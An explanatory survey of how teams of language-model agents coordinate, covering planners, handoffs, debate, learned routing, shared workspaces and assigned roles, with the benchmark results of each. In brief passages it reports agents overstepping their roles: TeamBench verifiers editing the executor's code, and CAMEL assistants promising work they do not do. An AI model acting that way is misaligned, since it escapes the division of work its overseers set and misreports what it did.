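The time a team takes to answer the same question can vary widely from run to run, depending on the route it takes. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces M1-Parallel, which uses this variation by starting several complete Magentic-One teams on one task. Each team has its own planner and its own plan, and a manager above them collects the answers. If a team fails, the manager uses the record of failed plans to write that team a new plan.

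In one mode, the first team to answer ends the run. On GAIA's 165 validation questions, three GPT-4o teams finished 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as a single team and solved about as many tasks. On the easiest questions, the fastest of the three teams averaged 125 seconds and 5 steps, compared with 301 seconds and 12 steps for the slowest.

Cost rose more slowly than the number of teams, because all teams stop when the fastest one finishes. If every team spends money at the same rate, three teams that finish 1.7 times as fast as one should cost 3 / 1.7 ≈ 1.8 times as much. Zhang and colleagues measured a cost of 1.7 to 1.8 times that of one team. Five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as one and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much, so the two extra teams added little speed.

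In the other mode, the manager waits for all the teams to finish, then a model reads their logs and answers and picks one answer. Three teams solved nine more of the 165 tasks than one team, at 2.5 to 3.4 times the cost, and usually took longer. The model often did better than a majority vote, but it sometimes passed over a correct answer that one of the teams found. Asking for deliberately different plans did not help on the easiest questions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the manager added needless steps to make the plans differ.

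### Where a central planner fails

Each team depends on its planner to divide the work sensibly, whether one team runs or five. If the planner decides that the task needs only a low, a high and a multiplication, the Coder may write a script that runs without errors but does the wrong calculation. Replanning helps only if the planner notices a problem, and such a script gives no obvious sign of one. Fourney and colleagues found runs in which the planner kept directing workers to repeat the same faulty approach.

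The planner can limit the damage by planning fewer steps at a time. *E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to set one intermediate goal, called a milestone, and to plan only the subtasks that lead to it. The planner sees the results before it sets the next milestone. In the share-price task, the first milestone could be a table of dated prices. Before asking anyone to calculate a profit, the planner would then have the table in its history and a better chance of noticing that the high came first.

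Workers that see only part of the task depend on the planner to pass on what they need. The error analysis of Magentic-One includes runs in which instructions were vague, two agents looked up the same order history, or the planner had to decide without findings that the WebSurfer and the FileSurfer had not reported. In the system of Liu and colleagues, the plan for each milestone lists the subtasks whose output each subtask needs. The planner therefore has to state these dependencies before the work starts, though it may overlook one.

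The planner's own context fills up because it reads every report. Suppose each step adds an instruction of 200 tokens and a report of 1,000. Over 20 steps, the planner reads 1,200 × 190 = 228,000 tokens of history, by the same sum as for a group chat. If it clears the history after step 10, it reads 2 × 1,200 × 45 = 108,000 tokens, plus the ledger. But Magentic-One clears its history only when it revises the plan after a stall, so the history keeps growing throughout a long run that goes well.

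The team also has to wait for the planner between steps. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a team spent 13 minutes and 20 steps on a question and still got it wrong. Running several teams hides some of this delay, but each team works one step at a time. Liu and colleagues' planner starts independent subtasks together, and between 16.7% and 40.4% of its calls to workers ran in parallel. The share-price task would gain almost nothing from this because it is sequential.

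### Cheaper and trained planners

Some tasks hardly need a planning model. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, uses two ledgers modelled on Magentic-One's but replaces the planner with ordinary code. The code assigns each subtask when the results it depends on are ready, checks the output, and retries a failed subtask up to a fixed limit. Only the workers call a language model. This is possible because the researchers know in advance which subtasks exist and in what order they must run. The code cannot add a step if the task turns out to need one.

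When the order of agents isn't known, a small trained model can replace a large one for choosing the next agent. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a team that repairs plans written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. An earlier version called a frontier model at every step for this choice alone. The new version uses a small model trained on past runs that ended in a valid plan. Each step in those runs pairs a situation with a reasonable choice of agent, though not necessarily the best one.

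In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to write instructions for larger models and determine how they communicate. The planner has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The planner and its workers together did better on hard programming and science questions than any of the workers alone.

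A planner can also learn when not to split a task. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another 7-billion-parameter model that either answers directly or divides the task into subtasks and picks a model and a type of action for each. Its reward for a correct answer is 1 − 0.1c, where c is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct answer earns at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the planner can't raise its reward by giving up a correct answer to cut costs.

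Across 13 benchmarks, Uno-Orchestra solved 77.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, at about $0.10 per question. AgentOrchestra, the strongest planner-led rival without this training, averaged about 66% at $1.21 per question. With the same workers, training raised the small planner's score from 48.1% to 77.0%.

The gains were uneven, however. Uno-Orchestra scored 66.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while AgentOrchestra scored 31.2%. AgentOrchestra was slightly ahead on GAIA (83.4% to 82.0%) and on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software (82.4% to 81.8%). Cui and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that a planner can save money by not splitting simple questions than that it can split long tasks better.

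Liu and colleagues tested their milestone planner on long tasks as well as mathematics. During training, they go back to a point in a run, try different milestones or plans from there, and compare the results and costs. This lets them credit a particular decision, whereas a single score for the whole run could reflect a worker's luck. With workers running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, their system solved 45.7% of the GAIA questions, compared with 31.7% for AutoGen and 43.1% for the best rival, which also had a trained planner. Across all seven benchmarks and both sets of workers, it beat the best rival by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

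Liu and colleagues ran every competing method's planner on the same 7-billion-parameter model, which isolates the effect of the method but doesn't show how these small planners would compare with a prompted frontier model. When they removed the separate reward for limiting cost, performance fell only slightly, but the workers used 24% to 82% more tokens.

The decision to stop has received less attention. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, divides a planner's job into five decisions: when to create an agent, which agent gets the work, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. None of the methods it covers trains the decision to stop explicitly. Liu and colleagues' system came out later, and its planner chooses when to finish, but the training directly rewards only its milestones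 and plans.

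## How agents coordinate without a planner

A team without a planner still has to split its work, choose who acts next and decide when to stop. With handoffs, the agent that has the task makes these decisions. In a debate, every agent attempts the whole task and a vote decides the answer. In AgentNet, a research system, each agent does a task or passes it on, depending on what it has learned from earlier tasks. In a shared workspace, agents pick tasks from a common list and leave their results where the others can use them.

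### Handoffs

An agent hands off a half-finished task by calling a tool. OpenAI introduced this pattern in an experimental project called Swarm, and AutoGen's Swarm team uses it too. For each agent, the developer lists the other agents it may hand off to, and AutoGen gives it one tool per listed agent, such as transfer_to_flights_refunder. Calling the tool adds a handoff message to the shared conversation. In Microsoft's source code for the team, only a new handoff changes the speaker, so an agent that does not hand off gets another turn.

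In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for a refund on a flight. A general travel agent hands the request to a refund agent, which asks for the flight number and hands off to the customer, stopping the run until the customer replies. The refund agent then calls its refund tool and hands the task back to the travel agent, which confirms the refund and writes TERMINATE. The exchange takes six model calls, three of which only pass control.

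An agent can also call another agent as a tool, in which case the caller stays responsible for the task and gets control back when the subtask is done. After a handoff, the receiving agent takes over the whole task and doesn't have to return it.

The developer still controls which handoffs are possible. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes a shop's support team with agents for triage, orders, returns and fraud. The returns agent can pass a suspicious request to the fraud agent with a handoff tool described as "Suspected return fraud or abuse", which helps the model judge when to use it. The fraud agent has no handoff tools, so it can't pass requests on. The Python version of Microsoft Agent Framework lets every agent hand off to every other if the developer declares no links, whereas the .NET version allows only declared links.

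### What the next agent gets to read

Frameworks differ in how much of the history they pass on. AutoGen's Swarm agents share a single conversation, which includes the text of tool results. *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation*, a Microsoft training unit for Agent Framework, says that every agent has the full conversation when it takes over. But Microsoft's reference documentation says that tool calls and their results stay with the agent that made the calls.

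Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, passes different information between agents in its Python and TypeScript versions. In Python, the next agent gets the original request, the list of agents that have worked on it, the notes they stored and the handoff message. In TypeScript, it gets only the handoff message and any data the sender attached. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether teams of agents keep to their permissions, also passes on only a brief, which must include the current subtask, the evidence, the steps already done and the tool results.

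These differences can change the answer to the share-price task. Suppose a Swarm team has a fetcher that downloads prices, an analyst that calculates and a writer that saves files:

| Step | Active agent | Action | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetcher | Calls the price tool, which returns 30 dated prices | Fetcher, since it has not handed off |
| 2 | Fetcher | Reports a low of $180 and a high of $200, then calls transfer_to_analyst | Analyst |
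| 3 | Analyst | Reads the table and sees that the high came nine days before the low | Analyst |
| 4 | Analyst | Asks whether to use the best trade in date order, then calls transfer_to_user | User; the run stops |
| 5 | Analyst | Calculates the profit the user asked for, then calls transfer_to_writer | Writer |
| 6 | Writer | Saves the file and writes TERMINATE | None |

If the developer moved this team to Agent Framework without changing the instructions, the price table would stay in the fetcher's session. The analyst would receive "low $180, high $200", multiply the difference by 200 and pass the result, $4,000, to the writer. Microsoft advises developers to have agents return complete, structured results instead of summaries. Here, the fetcher's instructions would have to require a date next to each price.

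A model may call several tools in one response. In the code of Microsoft's *Handoffs*, which builds the handoff pattern from AutoGen's Core layer, if a fetcher calls the price tool and transfer_to_analyst together, the analyst receives a history without the prices. The fetcher then continues working when the prices arrive, so two agents are working on the task at once. Microsoft recommends turning off parallel tool calls in Swarm teams because the model might otherwise hand off to two agents in the same turn.

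### What a handoff message loses

*AgentAsk* (2025) sorts the handoff errors in a corpus of 824 annotated cases into four types. Corrupted intermediate results make up 36.8%, and missing data, such as a report of "$4,000" without the dates, makes up 29.1%. Ambiguous references account for 27.3%. In the remaining 6.8%, the work does not suit the agent that receives it.

A message can also mention a problem but understate its importance. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied cases in which an upstream agent had correctly found something that had to be resolved before anyone acted. The requirement always survived when the next agent received a direct record of the state. A compressed summary, or a plan that had absorbed the finding, often turned the requirement into a caveat that the agent could acknowledge and ignore. In the share-price task, "do not save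 the file until the dates are in order" could become "note that the dates may matter".

The next agent may not use a message even if it is correct. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) reports that a receiving model may repeat an operation that the message records as complete. This does little harm if the operation is saving a file, but repeating a refund costs money.

Passing on everything has its own cost, because models make more mistakes as their context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates the two effects with a quantity called the handoff tax, h:

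h = G_M − G_H + A

G_M is the negative logarithm of the chance of success when the agent starts from a summary, and G_H is the same quantity when it starts from the full history. A is the extra loss caused by reading the longer history. The loss from details missing from the summary is h = G_M − G_H + A. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the summary and 95% of the time with the full history, and A is 0.03. Then h = 0.105 − 0.051 + 0.03 = 0.084. An agent that had all the details without having to read the long history would succeed about 98% of the time, so the missing details lower the success rate by about eight percentage points, more than the five-point difference between the summary and the full history.

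### Tasks that go back and forth

Suppose the analyst needs closing prices, but the fetcher's tool returns only daily highs and lows. The analyst hands the task back, the fetcher calls its tool again and returns the same table, and the analyst hands the task back again. Every tool call succeeds and every handoff is valid, so no error appears. AutoGen's Swarm team has no default turn limit and runs indefinitely unless the developer sets a stop condition. Without a turn limit, a single agent that neither hands off nor writes the stop word can also keep taking turns.

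*Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a loop of 54 calls that ended only because a person noticed it. The calls succeeded but no longer changed the outcome. Handoff loops fail in the same way, though this was not specifically a handoff loop. This was the most common kind of failure for delegated work in the paper's corpus.

Limits on handoffs are the usual defence. The Python version of Strands Agents stops a team after 20 handoffs or 15 minutes by default, while the TypeScript version has no default limit and only prints a warning. The Python version can also check for repetition. In one example, the last eight agents to run must include at least three different ones. This rule would stop the loop between the fetcher and the analyst but miss a loop of three agents. It would also stop a writer and an editor that were making steady progress on a draft.

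According to Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, Agent Framework detects circular routing. Microsoft still tells developers to stop a chain after three or four handoffs, because the growing history raises costs and can hurt performance, and to escalate after two failed attempts. In both cases the task goes to a "hub orchestrator", so its version of peer-to-peer coordination keeps a central agent as a fallback.

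### Debate with voting

In a debate, each agent receives the whole task, so nobody has to split it. A debate of d rounds runs as follows:

```
round 1: every agent answers the task alone
rounds 2 to d: every agent reads the others' latest answers and writes a new one
after round d: the program counts the answers and returns the most common one
```

Some versions stop early if all the answers agree. The program that counts the votes does not evaluate the answers, so the outcome depends only on what the agents wrote.

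Suppose four agents debate the share-price task. In round 1, three answer $4,000 and one points out that the high came first. In round 2, the three can check the dates and change their answers. But the fourth might instead conclude that it misread the question, since the other three disagree, and the vote for $4,000 would then be unanimous.

Voting helps most when agents make their mistakes independently. If each of three agents is right 70% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. With five agents, the chance of a correct majority is 83.7%. But if all the agents make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, however many agents vote. And if each agent is right only 40% of the time, three independent agents reach a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. A debate makes the answers less independent, so it improves on a plain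 vote only if correct arguments persuade more agents than wrong ones do.

Debates also waste time because no agent can start the next round until the slowest one has finished (Mao, Gu and colleagues, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, 2026). If four agents take 20, 25, 30 and 90 seconds, the round takes 90 seconds, and the three faster agents wait a combined 195 seconds, more than half of the 360 agent-seconds in the round.

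### Counting the messages

A planner with n workers sends n instructions and receives n reports, so one round takes 2n messages. If each of n peers reads every other peer's answer, each receives n − 1 messages, so one round takes n(n − 1) messages.

| Agents doing the work | Star, 2n | All-to-all, n(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 |

The all-to-all design needs fewer messages than a central planner when there are fewer than three agents, and more when there are more than three. If each answer is 500 tokens long, four agents read 6,000 tokens in total in each exchange, and ten agents read 45,000. A three-round debate has two exchanges, because the agents answer alone in the first round, so four agents receive 24 messages in total from each other before they vote.

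The busiest agent reads about the same amount in both designs, since the planner reads n reports and each peer reads n − 1 answers. But every peer does this much reading, whereas workers under a planner read only their own instructions. A chain of handoffs avoids this repeated reading because only one agent acts at a time, but its agents do not work in parallel.

### Routing that learns from earlier tasks

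Agents that hand off tasks usually use short descriptions that the developer wrote to choose the recipient. In *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the agents learn from experience who is good at what. Each agent has a router, which decides what to do with a task, and an executor, which does the work. Both run on a language model.

When a task arrives, the system converts it into a list of numbers that describes the skills it needs. Each agent has a similar list for the skills it has, and the agent with the closest match gets the task first. Its router then has three options:

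- Execute: do the whole task.
- Split: do the part that suits the agent and send the rest to the best match for it.
- Forward: pass the whole task on, unchanged.

An agent that splits a task passes on its results but not its reasoning, so that a bad split doesn't mislead the next agent. The task ends when an agent executes it or when all its parts are complete.

The system then updates three records. The strength of the link between two agents that worked together becomes

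w_new = α × w_old + (1 − α) × S,

where S measures how well the task went and α determines how much the past counts. With α = 0.8, a link of strength 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a complete success (S = 1). After three complete failures in a row (S = 0) it falls to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, and a threshold of 0.3 would remove it. A similar formula updates each agent's skills. Each agent also stores steps from past tasks and retrieves the most similar ones when it faces a new task. When this memory is full, a model judges which entry is the least useful and drops it. In Peng and colleagues' version, the router considers the request, its own agent's skills, neighbouring agents, link strengths and stored experience.

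Training seems to help AgentNet. With three agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it solved 86% of 100 reasoning questions after training on 627 others, and 76% without that training. On MATH problems, it scored 85% with training and 78% without. The test sets are small and the model is old, but training raised scores on all three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used. Peng and colleagues later used AgentNet as the peer-to-peer end of their scale, and an intermediate mix beat both ends in five of six settings.

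However, forwarding can waste many calls. In one of Yang and colleagues' worked examples, five agents have to choose the sentence with its adjectives in the right order. The first three forward the question without working on it, the fourth works out the order and the answer, and the fifth confirms it. The answer is correct, whereas a single agent got it wrong.

To prevent endless forwarding, AgentNet's algorithm stops when a task reaches an agent that has already had it. This is safer than counting handoffs, but it can end a run without an answer. In the algorithm as Yang and colleagues write it, an agent forwards a task to the best match other than itself. The first agent is the best match overall, so if the second agent also forwards the task, it goes back to the first and the run stops. In the worked example, the task goes to a different agent each time, so the working system evidently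 routes tasks more flexibly than the written rule allows.

Early chance events can also have lasting effects on learned routing. An agent that gets the first few tax questions gains experience with tax and will probably get more of them, even if another agent would have been better. And because the update formula applies only to agents that worked together, the system has no obvious way to restore a link it removed after a few unlucky failures.

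### A shared workspace

Agents can also coordinate without addressing each other. Around 1980, researchers built "blackboard" systems, including one for understanding speech, in which separate programs solved a problem by reading and writing a common store. Recent versions with language models mostly kept a control agent that chose which agent acted. Mao and colleagues removed it in a system called Decentralized Language Models, or DeLM.

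DeLM gives every agent the whole task, its own copy of the files and access to two shared structures. One is a task queue, where each item has a description, a status (open, claimed or done) and an owner. The other is the shared context, a log that agents can add to but not edit. An agent can post a fact with its evidence, an approach that failed or a summary of a finished subtask, and it can attach files.

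In DeLM, the first agent to start claims part of the work and posts other parts for its peers, so one agent briefly controls how the work is split. After that, any agent can add or claim items. Agents read new entries before starting a new problem and before submitting, and they post a result as soon as another agent could use it. Each agent checks its work against the original task and submits its own complete solution. No vote or reviewer chooses between the solutions.

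Mao and colleagues compared this with Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, working alone or directing their own subagents. DeLM ran on top of the same software and models. The tasks were ten long ones each from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a live command line, and DeepSWE v1.1, which tests software engineering. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost per task:

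| Tasks and model | One agent | With subagents | DeLM, 2 agents | DeLM, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7%, $9.01 | 71.7%, $25.80 | 85.0%, $13.65 | 81.7%, $23.90 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7%, $20.31 | 80.0%, $30.88 | 93.3%, $17.91 | 89.2%, $29.98 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3%, $9.40 | 90.0%, $24.97 | 98.3%, $16.83 | 90.0%, $30.87 |
| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7%, $12.01 | 50.0%, $19.83 | 88.3%, $12.15 | 90.8%, $24.49 |

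Two DeLM agents finished 1.25 to 2.02 times as fast as one agent, and four finished 1.34 to 2.49 times as fast. On a task that involved building a games console in software, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. Four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster.

The differences in success are less certain than those in speed. With ten tasks and three runs, the standard deviation was as high as 13 points. Mao and colleagues chose only tasks that took Codex at least 10 or 15 minutes, because a single agent often finishes a short task before coordination becomes useful. The 50% score for Claude Code with subagents was also partly due to a software limit that ended some runs after the main agent had waited 600 seconds.

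They also removed parts of the two-agent version of DeLM, one at a time, on Terminal-Bench. Each removal cut its speed to between 0.82 and 1.09 times that of a single agent. Hiding who was working on what slowed the team the most. Replacing the shared context with direct messages left the speed at 1.09 times with GPT-6 Astra and 1.03 times with Opus 5.5. But no removal lowered the success rate by more than 3.3 points, while the full system beat the single agents by 11.7 and 13.3 points. The removed parts therefore account for the gain in speed much better than for the extra tasks solved.

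### Double claims, locks and stale copies

Shared storage creates problems that messages do not, such as two agents claiming the same task. If two agents look at the queue at the same moment and see that "calculate the profit" is open, both can mark it as claimed and do the work. To prevent this, the system has to make checking the item and claiming it a single step. A common way is to use a lock, a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. In some large coding teams, the lock is a small file. The agent takes the lock, checks that the item is still open, writes its name beside it and releases the lock. In DeLM, the first claim wins and an agent can hold only one unfinished claim.

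Locks and claims can also block a team if an agent crashes while holding one, because the others may wait forever. DeLM's software therefore tracks whether each agent is still running, without relying on the agent to report it. If the owner of an item has stopped, an agent that needs the result builds it from whatever the owner shared.

Even when only one agent can claim each task, two agents can still do the same work under different names. In one run, two of four agents designing an optical device began to adjust the same five measurements. One read the other's entry in the shared context, ended its own search and went back to another part of the design.

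A stale read happens when an agent uses information that has since changed. The analyst might copy a price table just before the fetcher corrects a missing day, and the file would then contain a profit based on the old table. Shared files often change after an agent copies them. Across 720 agent runs, DeLM's agents copied shared files 5,237 times, and in 80.3% of the runs an agent later copied a newer version of a file it already had.

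DeLM lets agents work in parallel on separate copies of files. Locking every file during use would prevent stale reads, but the other agents would have to wait. An agent that finds a fault posts it as a new entry, and every agent has to deal with the reported faults that affect its solution before it submits. If copying a file would overwrite changes that DeLM cannot account for, DeLM blocks the copy, and the receiving agent has to reconcile the two versions. An agent still cannot use a correction that arrives after it has submitted.

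### What replaces the messages

An agent in a shared workspace posts each finding once, however many peers it has. Ten agents with one finding each write 10 entries, but they would send 90 messages if each one messaged every other agent directly. Agents read the workspace when their own work requires it, so no agent waits for a round to end.

Ten agents that each post one finding and read all the others still make 90 reads. They save tokens by making each read short. If each finding has a 5,000-token file and a 150-token summary, sending every file to every other agent takes 90 × 5,000 = 450,000 tokens. Reading all the summaries takes 90 × 150 = 13,500, and if each agent then opens two files, that adds 100,000. DeLM works this way, and each read returns only entries new to that agent.

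With GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, the shared context grew from about 7,300 tokens with two agents to 12,900 with four, and reading it rose from 9% to 18% of the total cost. With Opus 5.5, it rose only from 2% to 4%. Both shares roughly doubled with the number of agents, so a much larger team might spend a considerable part of its budget on reading. Larger teams also have more to reconcile. In three of the four comparisons, four agents solved fewer tasks than two. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop on Terminal-Bench to agents assembling more of their solutions from other agents' parts, where one fault can spoil several submissions.

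Notes in plain English are also poorly suited to exact data. On OOLONG, a benchmark that requires counting and comparing many entries, DeLM solved 53.3% of the questions. A system that stores the text as data and processes it with code solved 56.0%, and a combination of the two solved 64.0%. In the share-price task, the fetcher should therefore attach the prices as a file for the analyst's code to read, and use the log entry to record their source and any missing days.

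## What roles and structured messages add

Developers can give each agent a role, a short description of its job, so that a planner or another agent can choose which agent to hand work to. They can also require agents to send structured messages with fixed fields. This helps the receiving agent interpret a message correctly, and ordinary code can check the fields before the agent acts on them.

### Role-play prompting in CAMEL

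Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, replaced the human who normally prompts a chatbot with a second language model. A person supplies an idea and two roles, for example a trading bot, a stock trader and a Python programmer. One model call turns the idea into a specific task, such as a bot that trades on the mood of social media posts about a share. The stock trader then acts as the "AI user", which gives instructions, and the programmer acts as the "AI assistant", which carries them out:

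Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)
Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Here Mₜ is the record of all instructions and solutions so far, U is the AI user, A is the assistant, I is an instruction and S is a solution. The developer writes prompts only at the start, and from then on each agent's output prompts the other. The AI user splits the task and decides when it is done, so CAMEL is in effect a planner with one worker.

The two agents, both running on GPT-3.5, did not reliably keep to their roles. Li and colleagues saw assistants start giving orders, repeat an instruction instead of following it, or promise work and not do it. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely, even after noting that they were stuck. Much of the prompt is therefore rules to prevent these failures. The assistant must never give instructions, and it must begin each answer with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request." The program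 stops the conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, if the AI user gives none for three rounds, or after 40 messages.

In 453 votes on 100 tasks, people preferred CAMEL's solution 76.3% of the time and a single GPT-3.5 reply 10.4% of the time, with the rest draws. However, GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution before the vote. CAMEL's agents also had many turns instead of one, so the roles may account for only part of the difference.

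Wu and colleagues, however, observed that CAMEL failed to solve problems in most cases, mainly because its agents could not run tools or code, and concluded that simple role-playing is not enough. They describe only preliminary trials of CAMEL on maths problems, not a controlled test. The share-price task could fail in the same way. A stock trader could tell a programmer to download the prices, and the programmer could write a good script, but neither agent could run it.

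### AutoGen's speaker-selection pilot

The model behind AutoGen's group chat manager also uses roles to pick the next speaker. Wu and colleagues compared two prompts for this choice in their pilot study. One presents it as a role-play. The other, which they call task-based, puts the role information, the chat history and the next speaker's task into a single prompt. They tested both prompts with the four-agent team from the share-price example (user proxy, engineer, critic and executor) against AutoGen's standard pair of agents, on the same 12 hand-written tasks.

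| | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: tasks solved | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4: average model calls | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| GPT-4: termination failures | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5: tasks solved | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5: average model calls | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5: termination failures | 9 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's text, the role-play prompt led to fewer model calls and fewer termination failures than the task-based prompt, but the paper's figures contradict this. The role-play prompt needed more calls with both models, and neither group chat had a termination failure. The role-play group chat did use fewer calls than the two-agent pair.

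The success counts favour the role-play prompt, but 12 tasks are too few to show much. With GPT-4, the role-play prompt succeeded on three more tasks than the task-based prompt. The most favourable case for role-play is that it also succeeded on every task the task-based prompt solved. If the prompts were equally good, each of the three remaining tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and all three would favour the same prompt with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. Adding the two-task gap with GPT-3.5 lowers this to 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6%, but that treats the two models' results as independent even though they worked on the same tasks.

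It is also unclear how strictly the researchers counted successes. With GPT-3.5, the two agents solved eight of the 12 tasks but failed to terminate on nine, so at least five tasks count as solved even though the conversation did not end properly.

The pilot tests the wording of the manager's prompt. It doesn't test whether roles help, because both group chats had the same four roles and both selection prompts included them. The comparison with the two-agent pair doesn't isolate the effect of roles either, because it also changes the number of agents and the way speakers take turns.

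### Do assigned roles help newer models?

Role descriptions have uncertain effects even on a single model. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that telling a model it is an expert usually either helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the description could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) reports that a mathematician role did well on mathematics, but that general roles such as teacher or skeptic beat the matching expert on several tasks, and that the best role often changed with the model. The description "you are a veteran Wall Street analyst" may therefore work no better than "you calculate profits from price tables", and the second is more useful to an agent deciding whom to ask.

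A role can also determine who does what in a team, and Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate this effect in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their software separates the team's roles from the method that combines the agents' work, so they could change one and hold the other fixed. They tagged the team's chair as accountable for the result, then moved the tag to the critic or removed it.

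The tag made almost no difference with voting and debate, since neither method uses it. On school maths problems, the three versions averaged 57% to 60% for voting and 73% to 77% for debate. In another method, Blender, the accountable agent writes the final answer from the other agents' candidates. Moving the tag from the chair to the critic raised Blender's score on questions that draw on several documents from 0.34 to 0.42, and the score rose in all three repeats. The chair ran on GLM-5.2 and the critic on a DeepSeek model, so the tag mattered because it changed which model wrote the answer.

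Chen and colleagues also swapped whole sets of roles, including one based on the ministries of Tang-dynasty China, and scores changed by up to 0.20. But each score came from only ten questions, and single runs of teams that were identical in practice differed by about 0.17, so most of that change could be noise. No method clearly beat the strongest model answering alone.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues that strong models do better when they choose their own roles. In one design, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked in parallel. In the other, agents worked in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat the task out. On complex business tasks with 16 agents, the second design did better with all three models:

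| Model | Coordinator assigns roles | Agents choose roles in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 |
| GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 |

These figures are quality scores from a language model, on synthetic tasks. The agents that worked in turn could see each other's results, while the coordinator's workers could not, so the gap may have little to do with who chose the roles. A separate test compared fixed roles with free choice more directly. Fixed roles lowered the score with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.594 to 0.574 but raised it with GLM-5 from 0.519 to 0.574. Dochkina infers that weaker models need fixed roles and stronger ones don't, though two models and gaps this small are weak evidence.

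An older result from Wu and colleagues fits this idea. They compared a team that had a separate safety checker with a single agent that both wrote supply-chain code and checked its safety. On 100 coding tasks, the separate checker improved the score for detecting unsafe code, which counts both missed dangers and false alarms, by 35% with GPT-3.5 but only 8% with GPT-4.

Roles learned from experience may be better than hand-written ones. *ExRole* (2026) derives roles from records of earlier team runs, and on two question-answering benchmarks they beat hand-written roles, random roles and no roles. But the method also trains part of the model for each role, so the gain did not come from the role descriptions alone.

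A prompt can ask an agent to keep to a role, but agents often do work outside it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assigned roles to a planner, an executor and a verifier, either through prompts alone or through operating-system permissions as well. Across 400 valid runs, the pass rates did not differ significantly. But verifiers with only a prompt tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times when permissions enforced the roles. The pass rate alone would not show a developer that the verifier was often doing the executor's job instead of checking the work.

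### Documents instead of chat

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, put more weight on what agents pass to each other. Their system imitates a software company in which each role must produce a set document:

| Role | Main input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Requirements document |
| Architect | Requirements document | List of files, data structures and interfaces |
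| Project manager | System design | Task assignments |
| Engineer | Tasks and design | Code |
| Quality engineer | Code | Tests |

Agents publish these documents in a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived, so no manager has to choose who acts next. Subscriptions also reduce how much agents read, since the architect can skip the quality engineer's reports, whereas every member of an AutoGen group chat reads everything. The system's developer has fixed most of the division of work in advance, so MetaGPT is closer to a workflow than to either a planner-led team or a group of peers.

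Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev, a similar simulated company whose agents communicate through dialogue, on seven software projects:

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT without test runs | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the program runs (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections needed | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |

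Even when its engineer agent couldn't test code, MetaGPT produced programs that ran much better than ChatDev's, and its structured documents may be part of the reason. The documents made little difference to the number of human corrections, which fell mainly when the engineer could run tests. The two systems also differ in their prompts and roles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message format.

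Hong and colleagues also removed roles. An engineer alone produced programs that did not work (a score of 1) and needed 10 corrections, at a cost of $0.92. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4, reduced corrections to 2.5 and raised the cost to $1.39. This test covered only two tasks, and each added role also added a document, so it cannot separate the benefit of a role from the benefit of its document.

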